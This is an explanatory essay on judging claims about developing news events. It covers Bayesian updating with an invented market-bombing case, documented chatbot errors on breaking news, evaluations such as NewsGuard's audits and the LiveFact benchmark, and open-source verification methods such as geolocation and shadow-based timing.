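# How AI systems should judge claims about events whose facts are still being established

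## Why are claims about recent events hard to judge?

A developing event is a recent event whose important facts people are still establishing or disputing. Air strikes, shootings, arrests and coups usually start this way. Some are settled within hours, once the police name a suspect and nobody contests it, but others stay unsettled for years because the people who know most have reasons to keep quiet, or because nobody with the power to investigate cares to.

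People now ask AI systems about events while the evidence is still coming in. To answer, a system has to decide how far to believe a claim that may rest on a few phone videos and two contradictory statements. The problem is older than AI. Investigators who work from public images and records have developed methods for it, philosophers have long debated when to take another person's word, and probability theory provides the arithmetic for weighing evidence.

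### How evidence arrives

Posts from people nearby tend to come first, often within minutes. Being nearby helps with some questions about the event but hardly at all with others. A shopkeeper who hears a blast can report that it happened and roughly when, but can rarely tell from the sound whether it was a bomb or a gas cylinder. Other users then copy the posts, rewrite the captions and mix in footage from older events.

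Governments, armed groups, police forces or companies issue statements about an event, usually on the day it happens. Many of them gain or lose by what others believe about it. They may also hold the best records of the event, such as flight logs or radar tracks, so the party best able to settle a question sometimes has the most to lose from an honest answer.

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press, which sell their reports to other outlets, quickly pass on statements about an event and name the speaker. Hundreds of newspapers and websites may then carry the same report, so a claim that appears in forty places may come from a single spokesman.

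Photographs, videos, satellite images, debris, logs and contracts are documentary evidence, which people can examine without relying on anyone's word, but all of it can be falsified. Generative AI now produces convincing footage of bombed airports and downed aircraft. Because such fakes exist, someone incriminated by a real video can call it a fabrication, and the public has more reason than before to believe the claim. Hany Farid, who studies media forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, is among the researchers who warn of this "liar's dividend" in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025).

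A usable satellite image of an event may take hours or days to become available, longer if there is cloud, and longer still if the company that owns it withholds it. Images taken before and after the event can show damage, such as a missing roof, and narrow down when it happened, but they seldom show who caused it.

Formal inquiries come last. A court, a safety board or a United Nations commission may be able to summon witnesses and demand documents, which no journalist can do, but its findings often take months or years. Sometimes the government under suspicion runs the inquiry, or no inquiry takes place.

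### One event, several questions

Suppose an explosion hits a market in a rebel-held town. (The case and its numbers are invented.) Within three hours, the rebels say that the government's air force deliberately bombed the market and killed 60 people. The government denies any strike in the area. Several videos show smoke, bodies and broken stalls.

"Is the rebels' claim true?" is a poor question to ask at this point, because the claim contains several factual questions that can have different answers. These are its components: whether the event happened, where and when, by what means, who did it, with what intent, and how many people it harmed. Each can have its own credence, which is how probable someone takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A careful observer might hold these credences three hours after the blast:

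| Component | Version of it at issue | Evidence so far | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it happened | There was an explosion | Videos from several phones | 0.99 |
| Where and when | At the market, at about 10:40 | A shop sign in one video, a cluster of posts | 0.95 |
| By what means | An air-dropped bomb | Residents report a jet just before the blast | 0.70 |
| Who did it | The government's air force | It flies nearly all the jets in this war | 0.67 |
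| With what intent | The air force meant to hit the market | The rebels' word; a rebel depot stands nearby | 0.25 |
| How many it harmed | At least 10 dead | Bodies visible in the videos | 0.90 |
| How many it harmed | At least 60 dead | The rebels' word | 0.20 |

A whole claim can never be more probable than its least probable part, and it is usually much less probable. Suppose the observer gives a probability of 0.25 to the air force having bombed the market on purpose, and 0.3 to a toll of 60 or more if it did. The probability of the rebels' full statement is then 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. The statement as a whole is probably false, although its central fact, an explosion at a market, is close to certain. Labelling the whole statement "unconfirmed" hides that difference, and so does repeating it in full.

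### Updating on evidence

Probability theory offers a standard way to justify the figure of 0.70 for a bomb. It begins with a prior, the credence someone holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The observer might know that about one in four market explosions in this war came from an air-dropped bomb, and the rest from stray rockets, car bombs and accidents. The prior is then 0.25. This is 1 to 3 when expressed as odds, the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false.

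The evidence is the residents' report of a jet. Its weight depends on a comparison. How probable would such reports be if a bomb had fallen, and how probable if something else had caused the blast? The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If residents would report a jet in 70% of bombings, and in 10% of other explosions (jets pass over anyway, and frightened people misremember), the ratio is 7. Bayes' rule in odds form combines it with the prior:

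posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by 7 gives odds of 7 to 3. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 7/10, or 0.70.

The next day someone photographs the tail fin of an aircraft bomb in the crater. The observer judges that such a photograph is ten times more likely if a bomb fell than if none did, allowing for the chance that somebody planted the fin or reused an old picture. The odds rise from 7:3 to 70:3, and the credence to about 0.96. Multiplying the odds by ten is valid only if that factor takes account of the evidence already counted. If one rebel press officer had supplied both the witnesses and the photograph, the factor should be much less than ten.

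Two people can follow the rule correctly and still disagree. A second observer who thinks that only one market explosion in ten comes from a bomb starts at odds of 1:9. After the reports of a jet, this observer puts the probability of a bomb at 0.44, below one half, while the first observer puts it at 0.70. The photograph raises the second observer's estimate to 0.89. Strong evidence brings the two estimates closer together. In the early hours, when evidence is weak, much of the disagreement over "the facts" may come from different priors.

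The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, and so its strength, also depends on the question. Video of smoke over the stalls is very strong evidence that something exploded or burned. It is weak evidence about the means, because smoke would rise whether the market was bombed or a gas cylinder blew up, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The tail fin is strong evidence about the means, and nearly as strong about who was responsible, given who flies the jets. But it raises the credence in a deliberate attack on the market only from 0.25 to about 0.34, because the crew may have been aiming at the depot. That increase comes only from making an air force bomb more probable.

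In a real case, an observer has to estimate these ratios by judgement and can get them badly wrong. But to write them down, the observer has to ask how probable the same evidence would be if the claim were false, which people reading the news easily forget to do.

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence in claims matches how often those claims turn out to be true. If someone says they are 70% confident in each of a hundred claims and about seventy turn out to be true, they are well calibrated at that level, regardless of whether any particular claim is true.

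### How a chatbot comes by news

A language model learns from a fixed body of text that contains nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. For anything later, the system depends on retrieval, which means fetching documents, usually by web search, for the model to use when it answers.

*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), published in CJR by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that most platforms do not run a live search for every question, because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. Instead, an automated routing system decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context. The companies do not disclose how their routing works, and it can err, for instance by treating a question about this morning's events as one that old training data can answer. When US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás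 Maduro in January 2026, one version of ChatGPT in use had a training cutoff of September 2024. Within hours of the raid, it denied that he had been captured. Two days later, it answered the same question correctly after a search.

A model that wrongly denies a recent event without searching for it makes a mistake in reasoning as well as in fact. An event said to have happened after the training cutoff would be missing from the training data whether or not it happened. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and, by Bayes' rule, should not change the model's estimate of whether it happened. Without a search, the model has only its prior and the user's question, which is slight evidence for the event because a user who asks about something specific and surprising has usually seen some report of it.

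Searching gives an AI system only the evidence that is public at the time, and the system must still weigh it. Three hours after the market explosion, that evidence would consist largely of the rebels' statement, the government's denial and many copies of both. In many cases, the system would also be reading articles about the videos without examining the footage.

### How many people use AI for news

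The broadest figures come from the 2026 Digital News Report by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Among users, 35% turn to a chatbot for the latest news, and 33% ask it how reliable a news source is, which leaves part of the judgement to the chatbot.

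*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a separate Reuters Institute survey, reports that 9% of people across six countries use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Among those who used it for news in all nine countries surveyed, 72% trusted the answers.

Surveys disagree about whether more people in the United States are getting news from chatbots. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) describes a survey of 5,166 adults that Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in late August 2026. Pew's figures for the year, as reported in *Опрос* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, show that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% do so often, and 65% never do. But *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) lists the United States among the countries with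 no increase over the year, along with the UK, France and Germany. Some of the gap may be because the Reuters Institute asked about weekly use, while Pew asked about use "at least sometimes".

Few people go to a chatbot first when news breaks. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* reports that in a December 2025 survey, 1% of US adults named a chatbot as their usual first stop for more information about a breaking event, compared with 36% for a preferred news organisation, 28% for search engines and 19% for social media. But search engines now provide AI-generated answers too, and Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used these in the previous week. The Reuters Institute notes that Google doesn't show its version, AI Overviews, for some queries about breaking or developing news and shows links to original reporting instead,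 but still provides AI Overviews for background questions about the same story.

AI is still a minor source of breaking news, but its audience is growing and mostly trusts it. The Digital News Report found that asking follow-up questions is the most common use of chatbots for news, at 42% of users. These questions are harder to answer than requests for headlines because, when an event is still developing, they are often about facts that nobody has established yet.

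### Two opposite errors

An AI system can misjudge the market explosion by believing a claim too soon. It might read the rebels' statement in a dozen outlets and tell the user that the air force killed 60 people in a deliberate attack on a market. If it turns out that 22 people died and the target was the depot, the system has accused the air force of a crime based on its enemies' statement. Users may still believe that version long after it is corrected.

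The system can also withhold belief until an authority confirms the claim. Two days on, the tail fin has been photographed and the credence in a bomb is 0.96, but the system still answers that there is no confirmed evidence of an air strike and that the government denies one. This answer leaves the user far less sure than the evidence warrants, even though it looks cautious and each half of it may be defensible. It also lets whichever body the system is waiting for control the answer. Here that body is the government whose air force is accused, and it may never confirm a strike.

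The first error is too much confidence in a claim, and the second is too little. A crude rule for preventing one tends to cause the other. A system that repeated only what officials had confirmed would have left out the false death toll, but also the bomb. One that repeated whatever many outlets reported would have included both. Judging each part of the claim separately makes both errors easier to avoid, because the system can then say plainly that a bomb very probably hit the market, attribute the death toll to the rebels, and leave the question of intent open. A system can also make both errors in the same answer, by doubting an explosion that several people filmed while accepting one side's account of the motive.

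## How do chatbots go wrong on breaking news?

### Denying an event that happened

Hours after US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's answer included the words "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

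ChatGPT gave an outdated answer to a question about breaking news without searching the web, then answered the same question correctly two days later when it did search. *Wired* called such outdated answers "expected behavior", because a model has no information from after its knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center, writing in CJR, disagreed, arguing that if the cutoff were the limiting factor, ChatGPT's answers would have been consistently outdated. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times.

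This was not a controlled comparison. Coverage of the raid had grown by then, and OpenAI may have adjusted its system after the bad publicity. But news of the raid was already online when *Wired* asked, so a search would probably have found it. Perplexity's explanation also suggests that the problem was how its system handled the question. Spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on the answer. If surprising content can trigger that flag, the system will spend less computing power on questions about the most surprising news.

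The Tow Center calls the failure a product defect, since OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic all advertise web search as a way to get current answers. It also objects to the wording, because telling users that their premise is false can persuade them that someone has manipulated them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a user has read a few news alerts and is 90% sure that the raid took place, which is odds of 9 to 1. The answer "I haven't searched, and my training data stop in September 2024" should not change those odds, because the system could give it whether or not there had been a raid. "That didn't happen" sounds like the result of a check. If the user assumes that a chatbot is ten times as likely to give that answer when there was no raid, the odds drop to 9 to 10, and the user now thinks the raid slightly less likely than not. Perplexity's remark about misinformation also gives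 the user a reason to distrust the next alert.

### Accepting fake or misplaced material

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 to see how chatbots respond to false claims that are still spreading. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT 5, three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), and Grok 4, the chatbot built into the social network X. They asked it again after the fact check came out.

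In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the fact checks appeared and six after. Twenty-seven of the 33 involved a picture or video. In 14 of these, at least one model mistook a fake or edited image for a real one, such as an AI-generated picture of the broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. In another ten, models matched real footage to the wrong event. ChatGPT twice mistook fiction for combat footage, once from a video game and once from an Egyptian television series. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error once, dismissing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

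Some of the wrong answers were very precise. Grok mistook a clip of a fire in Glasgow for the result of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street, a date in October 2024 and the name of the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the clip first. Readers would normally take such details as a sign that someone had traced the video.

Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Error rates can't be calculated from these counts because Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked. Full Fact also chose claims that needed debunking, so the trial shows little about how the models do on ordinary news.

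The fact checks helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected themselves on other claims. Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. In the sixth, Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but claimed that he was not the mayor. So the models often gave the right answer once a person had worked it out and published it, but that is little help to someone who asks in the first few hours.

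OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had accessed the models through an API, the interface that software developers use, and OpenAI replied that this is not the typical ChatGPT experience. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. That seriously limits what the trial shows about a model's ability to examine a picture, but it doesn't excuse the answers, because a model that has not seen a picture has no basis for calling it genuine.

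Google complained that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the newest generation at the time. Google also reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. It ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, and by then a search could find published fact checks.

A chatbot's answers about the same video can also change within a day. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, footage of an attack on a school in the Iranian town of Minab began to circulate on X. *AI Fails & Newsroom Narratives*, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, reports that within 24 hours Grok attributed the video to a Taliban attack in Pakistan in 2014, a bombing in Kabul in 2021, and finally the recent strike in Iran. Grok supported these answers with old hoaxes and debunked material.

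At least two of the three answers had to be wrong, but a user who asked only once had no way to tell. An error about where a video comes from can also lead people to doubt that an event happened. Someone who is told that footage from Minab shows Pakistan in 2014 may well conclude that the people posting it are lying about the attack.

### Contradictory answers in the first hours

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, at a university in Utah. A day later, Perplexity's account on X replied that Kirk had never been shot and was "still alive". Grok's account described an authentic video of the shooting as a "meme edit" and said Kirk was fine. While the gunman was still at large, Grok also falsely claimed that CNN and the *New York Times*, among others, had identified him as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah. The Star's *False AI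 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report by the news agency AFP, found that the real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says Google's AI also spread misinformation, but an AI wrote that summary.

Grok was too doubtful that the shooting had happened and too confident about who fired. It is reasonable to start out doubting any single clip of a famous person being shot, since many such clips are fake, but here there were several videos of an attack at a public event. Hany Farid analysed a number of them and found no sign of tampering. The shooter's identity was much harder to establish, because there was almost no public evidence about it beyond rumour.

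Thousands of social media posts called Mallinson the culprit, and Grok probably picked up the rumour there. AFP describes a common pattern in which people rush to find out what happened and publicly reach false conclusions, which chatbots then repeat. Grok also falsely attributed the accusation to two large news organisations. A reader who would dismiss an anonymous post might believe the same accusation if it appeared to come from them.

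### A wrong answer inside an official report

The errors described so far misled members of the public. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error reached people who could order an armed operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

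ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command had information about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and entered it into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Only shortly before the operation did officials look more closely and discover how the analyst had produced it.

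The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone reading a chatbot's guess about a manifest might ask how the chatbot knows. But the usual format made the guess look like the documents commanders are used to trusting, and hid its source.

CNN's story is itself a claim about a disputed event, and some parts are better supported than others. It rests on four anonymous sources. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of them described armed personnel planning to board, and the other two described aircraft already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

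Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carries AFP's version, credits officials, while The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The newspapers were all retelling CNN's story, so their agreement on the other details is not additional evidence for them. It is fairly probable that an AI-assisted report led to preparations for a boarding, but the account of how close the two countries came to fighting is one source's opinion.

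### How often it happens

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has made the longest-running attempt to measure how common these errors are. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, NewsGuard's researchers take false claims spreading online and put each to the leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

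According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. The Decoder reports that the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. The companies had added web search and trained their products to answer more questions.

Because the chatbots refused less often in 2025, they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In 2024, 18% of responses repeated the claim and 31% were refusals, so the other 51% must have debunked it. By 2025 that share was 65%. The fall in refusals doesn't account for the whole rise in errors, however. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. NewsGuard's explanation is that searches bring in unreliable pages, some of which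 propagandists have planted to be found this way.

The average also combines very different rates. In August 2025, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims in 57% of answers and Perplexity in 47%. Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17% in a year, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude had not changed. None of the companies replied to NewsGuard's request for comment.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That may be an improvement on an earlier 35%, but results vary widely between audits. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, at 25%, down from 40% a month earlier. The January audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the result. A change of that size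 between audits may therefore reflect the choice of claims more than any change in the chatbots.

Critics say that the leading and malicious prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that this is deliberate, because real users do have agendas and some want help spreading propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but an average over all three kinds of prompt is not the error rate for neutral questions from curious users. Outsiders also get different results when they repeat the tests. NewsGuard attributes this to debunkings published since the original tests and to changes in the products. This explanation is plausible and fits Full Fact's experience, but it means that nobody can check an old score by running the test again.

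A more serious limitation is that every claim in the audit is false, so a chatbot that answered "that didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score. The audit therefore measures only the error of believing too soon, not the opposite error of rejecting true claims, and the chatbots that denied Maduro's capture might have done very well on it.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, used a wider sample. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, so it is not an error rate, though it is often quoted as one. Major accuracy problems, including outdated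 information, affected 20%. The graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and deciding whether a problem is "significant" takes some judgement.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported a more favourable result. The chatbots did "surprisingly well" in the experiment, which NPR ran with NewsGuard. Mike Caulfield, an expert on information literacy, told NPR that when he needs sources on an unfamiliar subject, he now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode rather than a traditional search engine. State propaganda may be an easier test than a shooting that happened an hour ago, because the same propaganda stories often circulate for months and fact-checkers have time to answer them.

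Newer models have since overtaken many of those tested. Full Fact used ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1, and NewsGuard was still testing ChatGPT-5.2 in May 2026. By December, OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's was Gemini 4. The old error rates probably overstate how often the newest models misread evidence. They are a better guide to failures that depend less on the model, such as when a routing system doesn't trigger a search, or a search finds only rumours because nothing better exists yet.

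### Answering as the evidence comes in

A good answer to a question about a developing event changes over time, so a single round of questions can't test whether a chatbot updates its answers well. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that releases evidence in stages. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had an OpenAI model write 4,392 claims about them, which human annotators checked and corrected. For each event, the benchmark provides separate sets of the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day itself, and three days after. The model being tested must label each claim real, fake or ambiguous.

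Xu and colleagues score the labels in two ways. In "classification mode" the correct label is the final one, whatever evidence the model had. In "inference mode" it is the label a human expert could justify from the evidence available at that stage, so a true claim counts as ambiguous until evidence confirms it. By this second standard, 3,698 of the claims were ambiguous three days before the headline, 1,598 on the day and 1,489 three days later.

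The table gives the percentage of correct labels in inference mode for six of the 18 models. The last row gives the score for a program that always answers "ambiguous".

| Model | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 76 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68 | 79 | 81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 | 80 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83 | 71 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 | 67 | 69 |
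| Always "ambiguous" | 84 | 36 | 34 |

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, shows overconfidence most clearly. Even with almost no information, it kept labeling claims real or fake, and it was correct about a quarter of the time. A chatbot is in a similar position when it answers a question about this morning's news without searching.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B looks far better in the first column. Xu and colleagues class it as "uncertainty aware" because on the earliest evidence it scores 38 points higher in inference mode than in classification mode. But it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived. A model that answers "ambiguous" too readily would produce the same pattern, so a high score at the first stage may reflect overuse of that label more than skill in judging evidence. None of the 18 models beat the fixed answer at the first stage. Xu and colleagues therefore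 also report a score that weights the three labels equally. The fixed answer would get about 30 out of 100 on this score, while GPT-5.2 gets 64, the best first-stage result.

OpenAI's two models show a milder version of the same trade-off. GPT-5.2 was much better than its predecessor at withholding judgment before the event, but slightly worse at reaching a verdict after it. Their averages across all the measures were almost equal, at 71.5 and 72.0. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest average, at 72.4.

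LiveFact is easier for models than a real crisis would be. Between the first stage and the second, 2,100 claims stop being ambiguous, but only 109 more do in the three days after the headline. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model will admit that it knows nothing yet, and little of it concerns evidence that stays contested for weeks. The material is also text, mostly in English, and the dataset keeps only the titles, sources and publication times of web pages, so a model cannot check headlines against videos or satellite images.

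## How do open-source investigators check what happened?

Open-source investigators examine the videos, satellite images and records that a text-only test leaves out. "Open source" means anyone could obtain the material, from social media posts to flight and ship trackers. The field is often called OSINT, for open-source intelligence. Some investigators work in newsrooms or for specialist groups such as Bellingcat, others for courts and human rights organisations, and many are volunteers.

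The best-known written standard for open-source investigators is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. The United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and released an advance version in 2020. They had courts in mind, so parts of it are stricter than a reporter on deadline can manage, but reporters follow much the same basic steps. To see how these steps work, suppose the best evidence of the invented market explosion is a 30-second phone video of smoke over broken stalls, posted by an unfamiliar account.

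### Finding the video and saving it

The investigator looks for the earliest copy of the video. A reverse image search uses a still from it to find matching pictures online. If the same clip appears in a post from two years ago, it can't show this morning's explosion. Old footage with a new caption is common. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that much of the viral imagery early in the war was AI-generated or old.

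A search that finds no older copy of a video is weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose a search would find an earlier copy of a recycled video 60% of the time. It would then find nothing for 40% of recycled videos and nearly all new ones, so a blank result is only about 2.5 times as likely if the video is new. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because the uploader may have deleted the original, or people may have shared the video in private groups before anyone posted it publicly.

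Then the investigator archives the post. This is urgent because platforms remove graphic material, so some of the most valuable evidence is also the most likely to disappear. OHCHR's minimum for a court is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The investigator should also record a hash, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, so anyone can later confirm that the file is the one the investigator downloaded. The investigator can use the hash to answer an accusation of doctoring the video, but it can't show whether the video was faked or altered before the download.

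Investigators often find it hardest to establish who filmed a video. The account's older posts may show whether its owner lives in the town, and its links to other accounts may show whether the owner works for one of the parties. If the owner claims to be a stallholder but posted from another continent that morning, someone else filmed the explosion. But the uploader may have received the clip from a cousin, and witnesses in a war have good reasons to stay anonymous. Metadata, the record of device, time and sometimes place that a camera writes into a file, would help, but social media platforms usually remove it. OHCHR does not rule out a video just because its author is unknown, since an investigator can authenticate it in other ways.

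### Working out where and when

To geolocate the video, the investigator lists the fixed things in it, such as a minaret, a water tower and a bend in the road, and looks for the same arrangement in satellite images. Many towns have a minaret near a water tower, but each further feature reduces the number of places that fit. The features can also show where the camera was. If the edge of the minaret lines up with the corner of a pharmacy, the camera must have been on the line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

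Geolocation can show that footage was filmed somewhere other than the place claimed. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes the early case of Frederick Cook, an explorer who claimed to have climbed Denali in 1906 and offered a photograph he said showed the summit. Investigators later matched it to a different mountain. The method fails when the frame contains no landmarks, when the satellite images are older than the buildings, or when the investigator stops at the first place that looks right. It also locates only the camera, which may be far from whoever fired the weapon.

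Chronolocation uses shadows, among other clues. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow on level ground is the tangent of the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. The elevation depends on the place, the date and the time of day:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, which depends on the date. The hour angle is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest. Suppose the market lies at 35 degrees north and the explosion happened at the March equinox, when the declination is zero. At 10:40 by the sun, the hour angle is 20 degrees and the formula gives an elevation of about 50 degrees. A 2.4-metre pole should then cast a shadow about 2 metres long. If the shadow in the video is 4 metres long, the video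 was filmed at about 8:35 or well into the afternoon, so it can't show an explosion at 10:40.

Shadows alone can't always establish when a video was filmed. The pole also casts a 2-metre shadow at 13:20, although it then points east of north instead of west. The sun takes nearly the same path in late March and late September every year, so the investigator needs other evidence of the date, such as weather records, a new advertisement or a half-finished building. Overestimating the shadow's length by 10% would move the estimated time from 10:40 to about 10:18, which could change whether the video seems to have been filmed before or after a known flight.

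### Identifying what exploded

Fragments in a crater can show what kind of weapon caused it. The investigator compares their shape, bolts and any lettering with photographs of known munitions. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) recommends a public database for this, the Open Source Munitions Portal. In the market case, a tail fin from an aircraft bomb is strong evidence that a gas cylinder did not cause the crater.

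Somebody may have carried the fin there from another crater, so the investigator should geolocate the photograph of it as well. It is also easier to tell from a fragment what type of weapon was used than who used it. If two air forces have the same bomb, the investigator can't tell from the fin which one dropped it, and the country that made the bomb may have had no part in the attack.

Identifying people is riskier. OHCHR warns that untrained people who compare faces or bodies can produce inaccurate and prejudicial results. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users compared the FBI's photographs of the suspects with pictures of a missing student and wrongly named him as one of the bombers. The authorities identified two other men the next day, and Reddit apologised to the student's family. After the Kirk shooting, people made the same error with even less evidence when they falsely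 accused Michael Mallinson.

### Comparing and publishing

A single video can mislead even if every landmark is right, so the investigator looks for other recordings. Two phones on opposite sides of the market should show the same column of smoke and the same order of events. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang follows the flash by two seconds, the camera was roughly 680 metres away. PITG also suggests the websites Flightradar24 and MarineTraffic, which track aircraft and ships.

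These comparisons make it hard to pass off a staged or edited scene as real, but they have limits. Military aircraft can fly without broadcasting the signals that public trackers pick up, so a tracking map that shows no aircraft is weak evidence that no jet was there. Two clips that seem to support each other may also be cropped from the same original.

Finally, the investigator publishes the details of the analysis, including the coordinates, the frames used, the satellite image dates and links to the archived posts. Others can then repeat the steps and catch mistakes without having to trust the investigator. OHCHR also asks for contrary evidence and an account of any gaps in the data. Full disclosure isn't always possible, because a camera's exact position can reveal which family filmed from its balcony.

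### Judging the source, the file and the content separately

The Berkeley Protocol divides verification into three analyses. In source analysis, investigators ask who made or posted the item, how honest that person has been before, and what they stand to gain. In technical analysis, they look for signs that someone altered the file, for instance in its metadata. In content analysis, they compare what the item shows with facts that others can check, such as the weather that day or the position of a building. OHCHR wants investigators to consider the results together and check whether they are consistent.

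Checks on footage, its source and its caption can give very different results. An unedited video of a fire in Glasgow can be falsely captioned "Tel Aviv". An honest aid worker can forward footage from the wrong town. A militia that regularly lies can post a genuine recording of an air strike. Someone who asked only whether the source was reliable would probably misjudge all three.

Intelligence services have similarly rated sources and information separately since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty Code. An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. NATO members still use the code.

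| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis to judge | 6 | No basis to judge |

The unknown account that posted the market video gets an F because it has no record, whereas an E is for sources with a history of false information. A rebel press office that has exaggerated death tolls for years might get an E, but its statement that a bomb fell can still get a 1 once other people have photographed the tail fin. The code exists partly to allow combinations like E1, even though they look strange.

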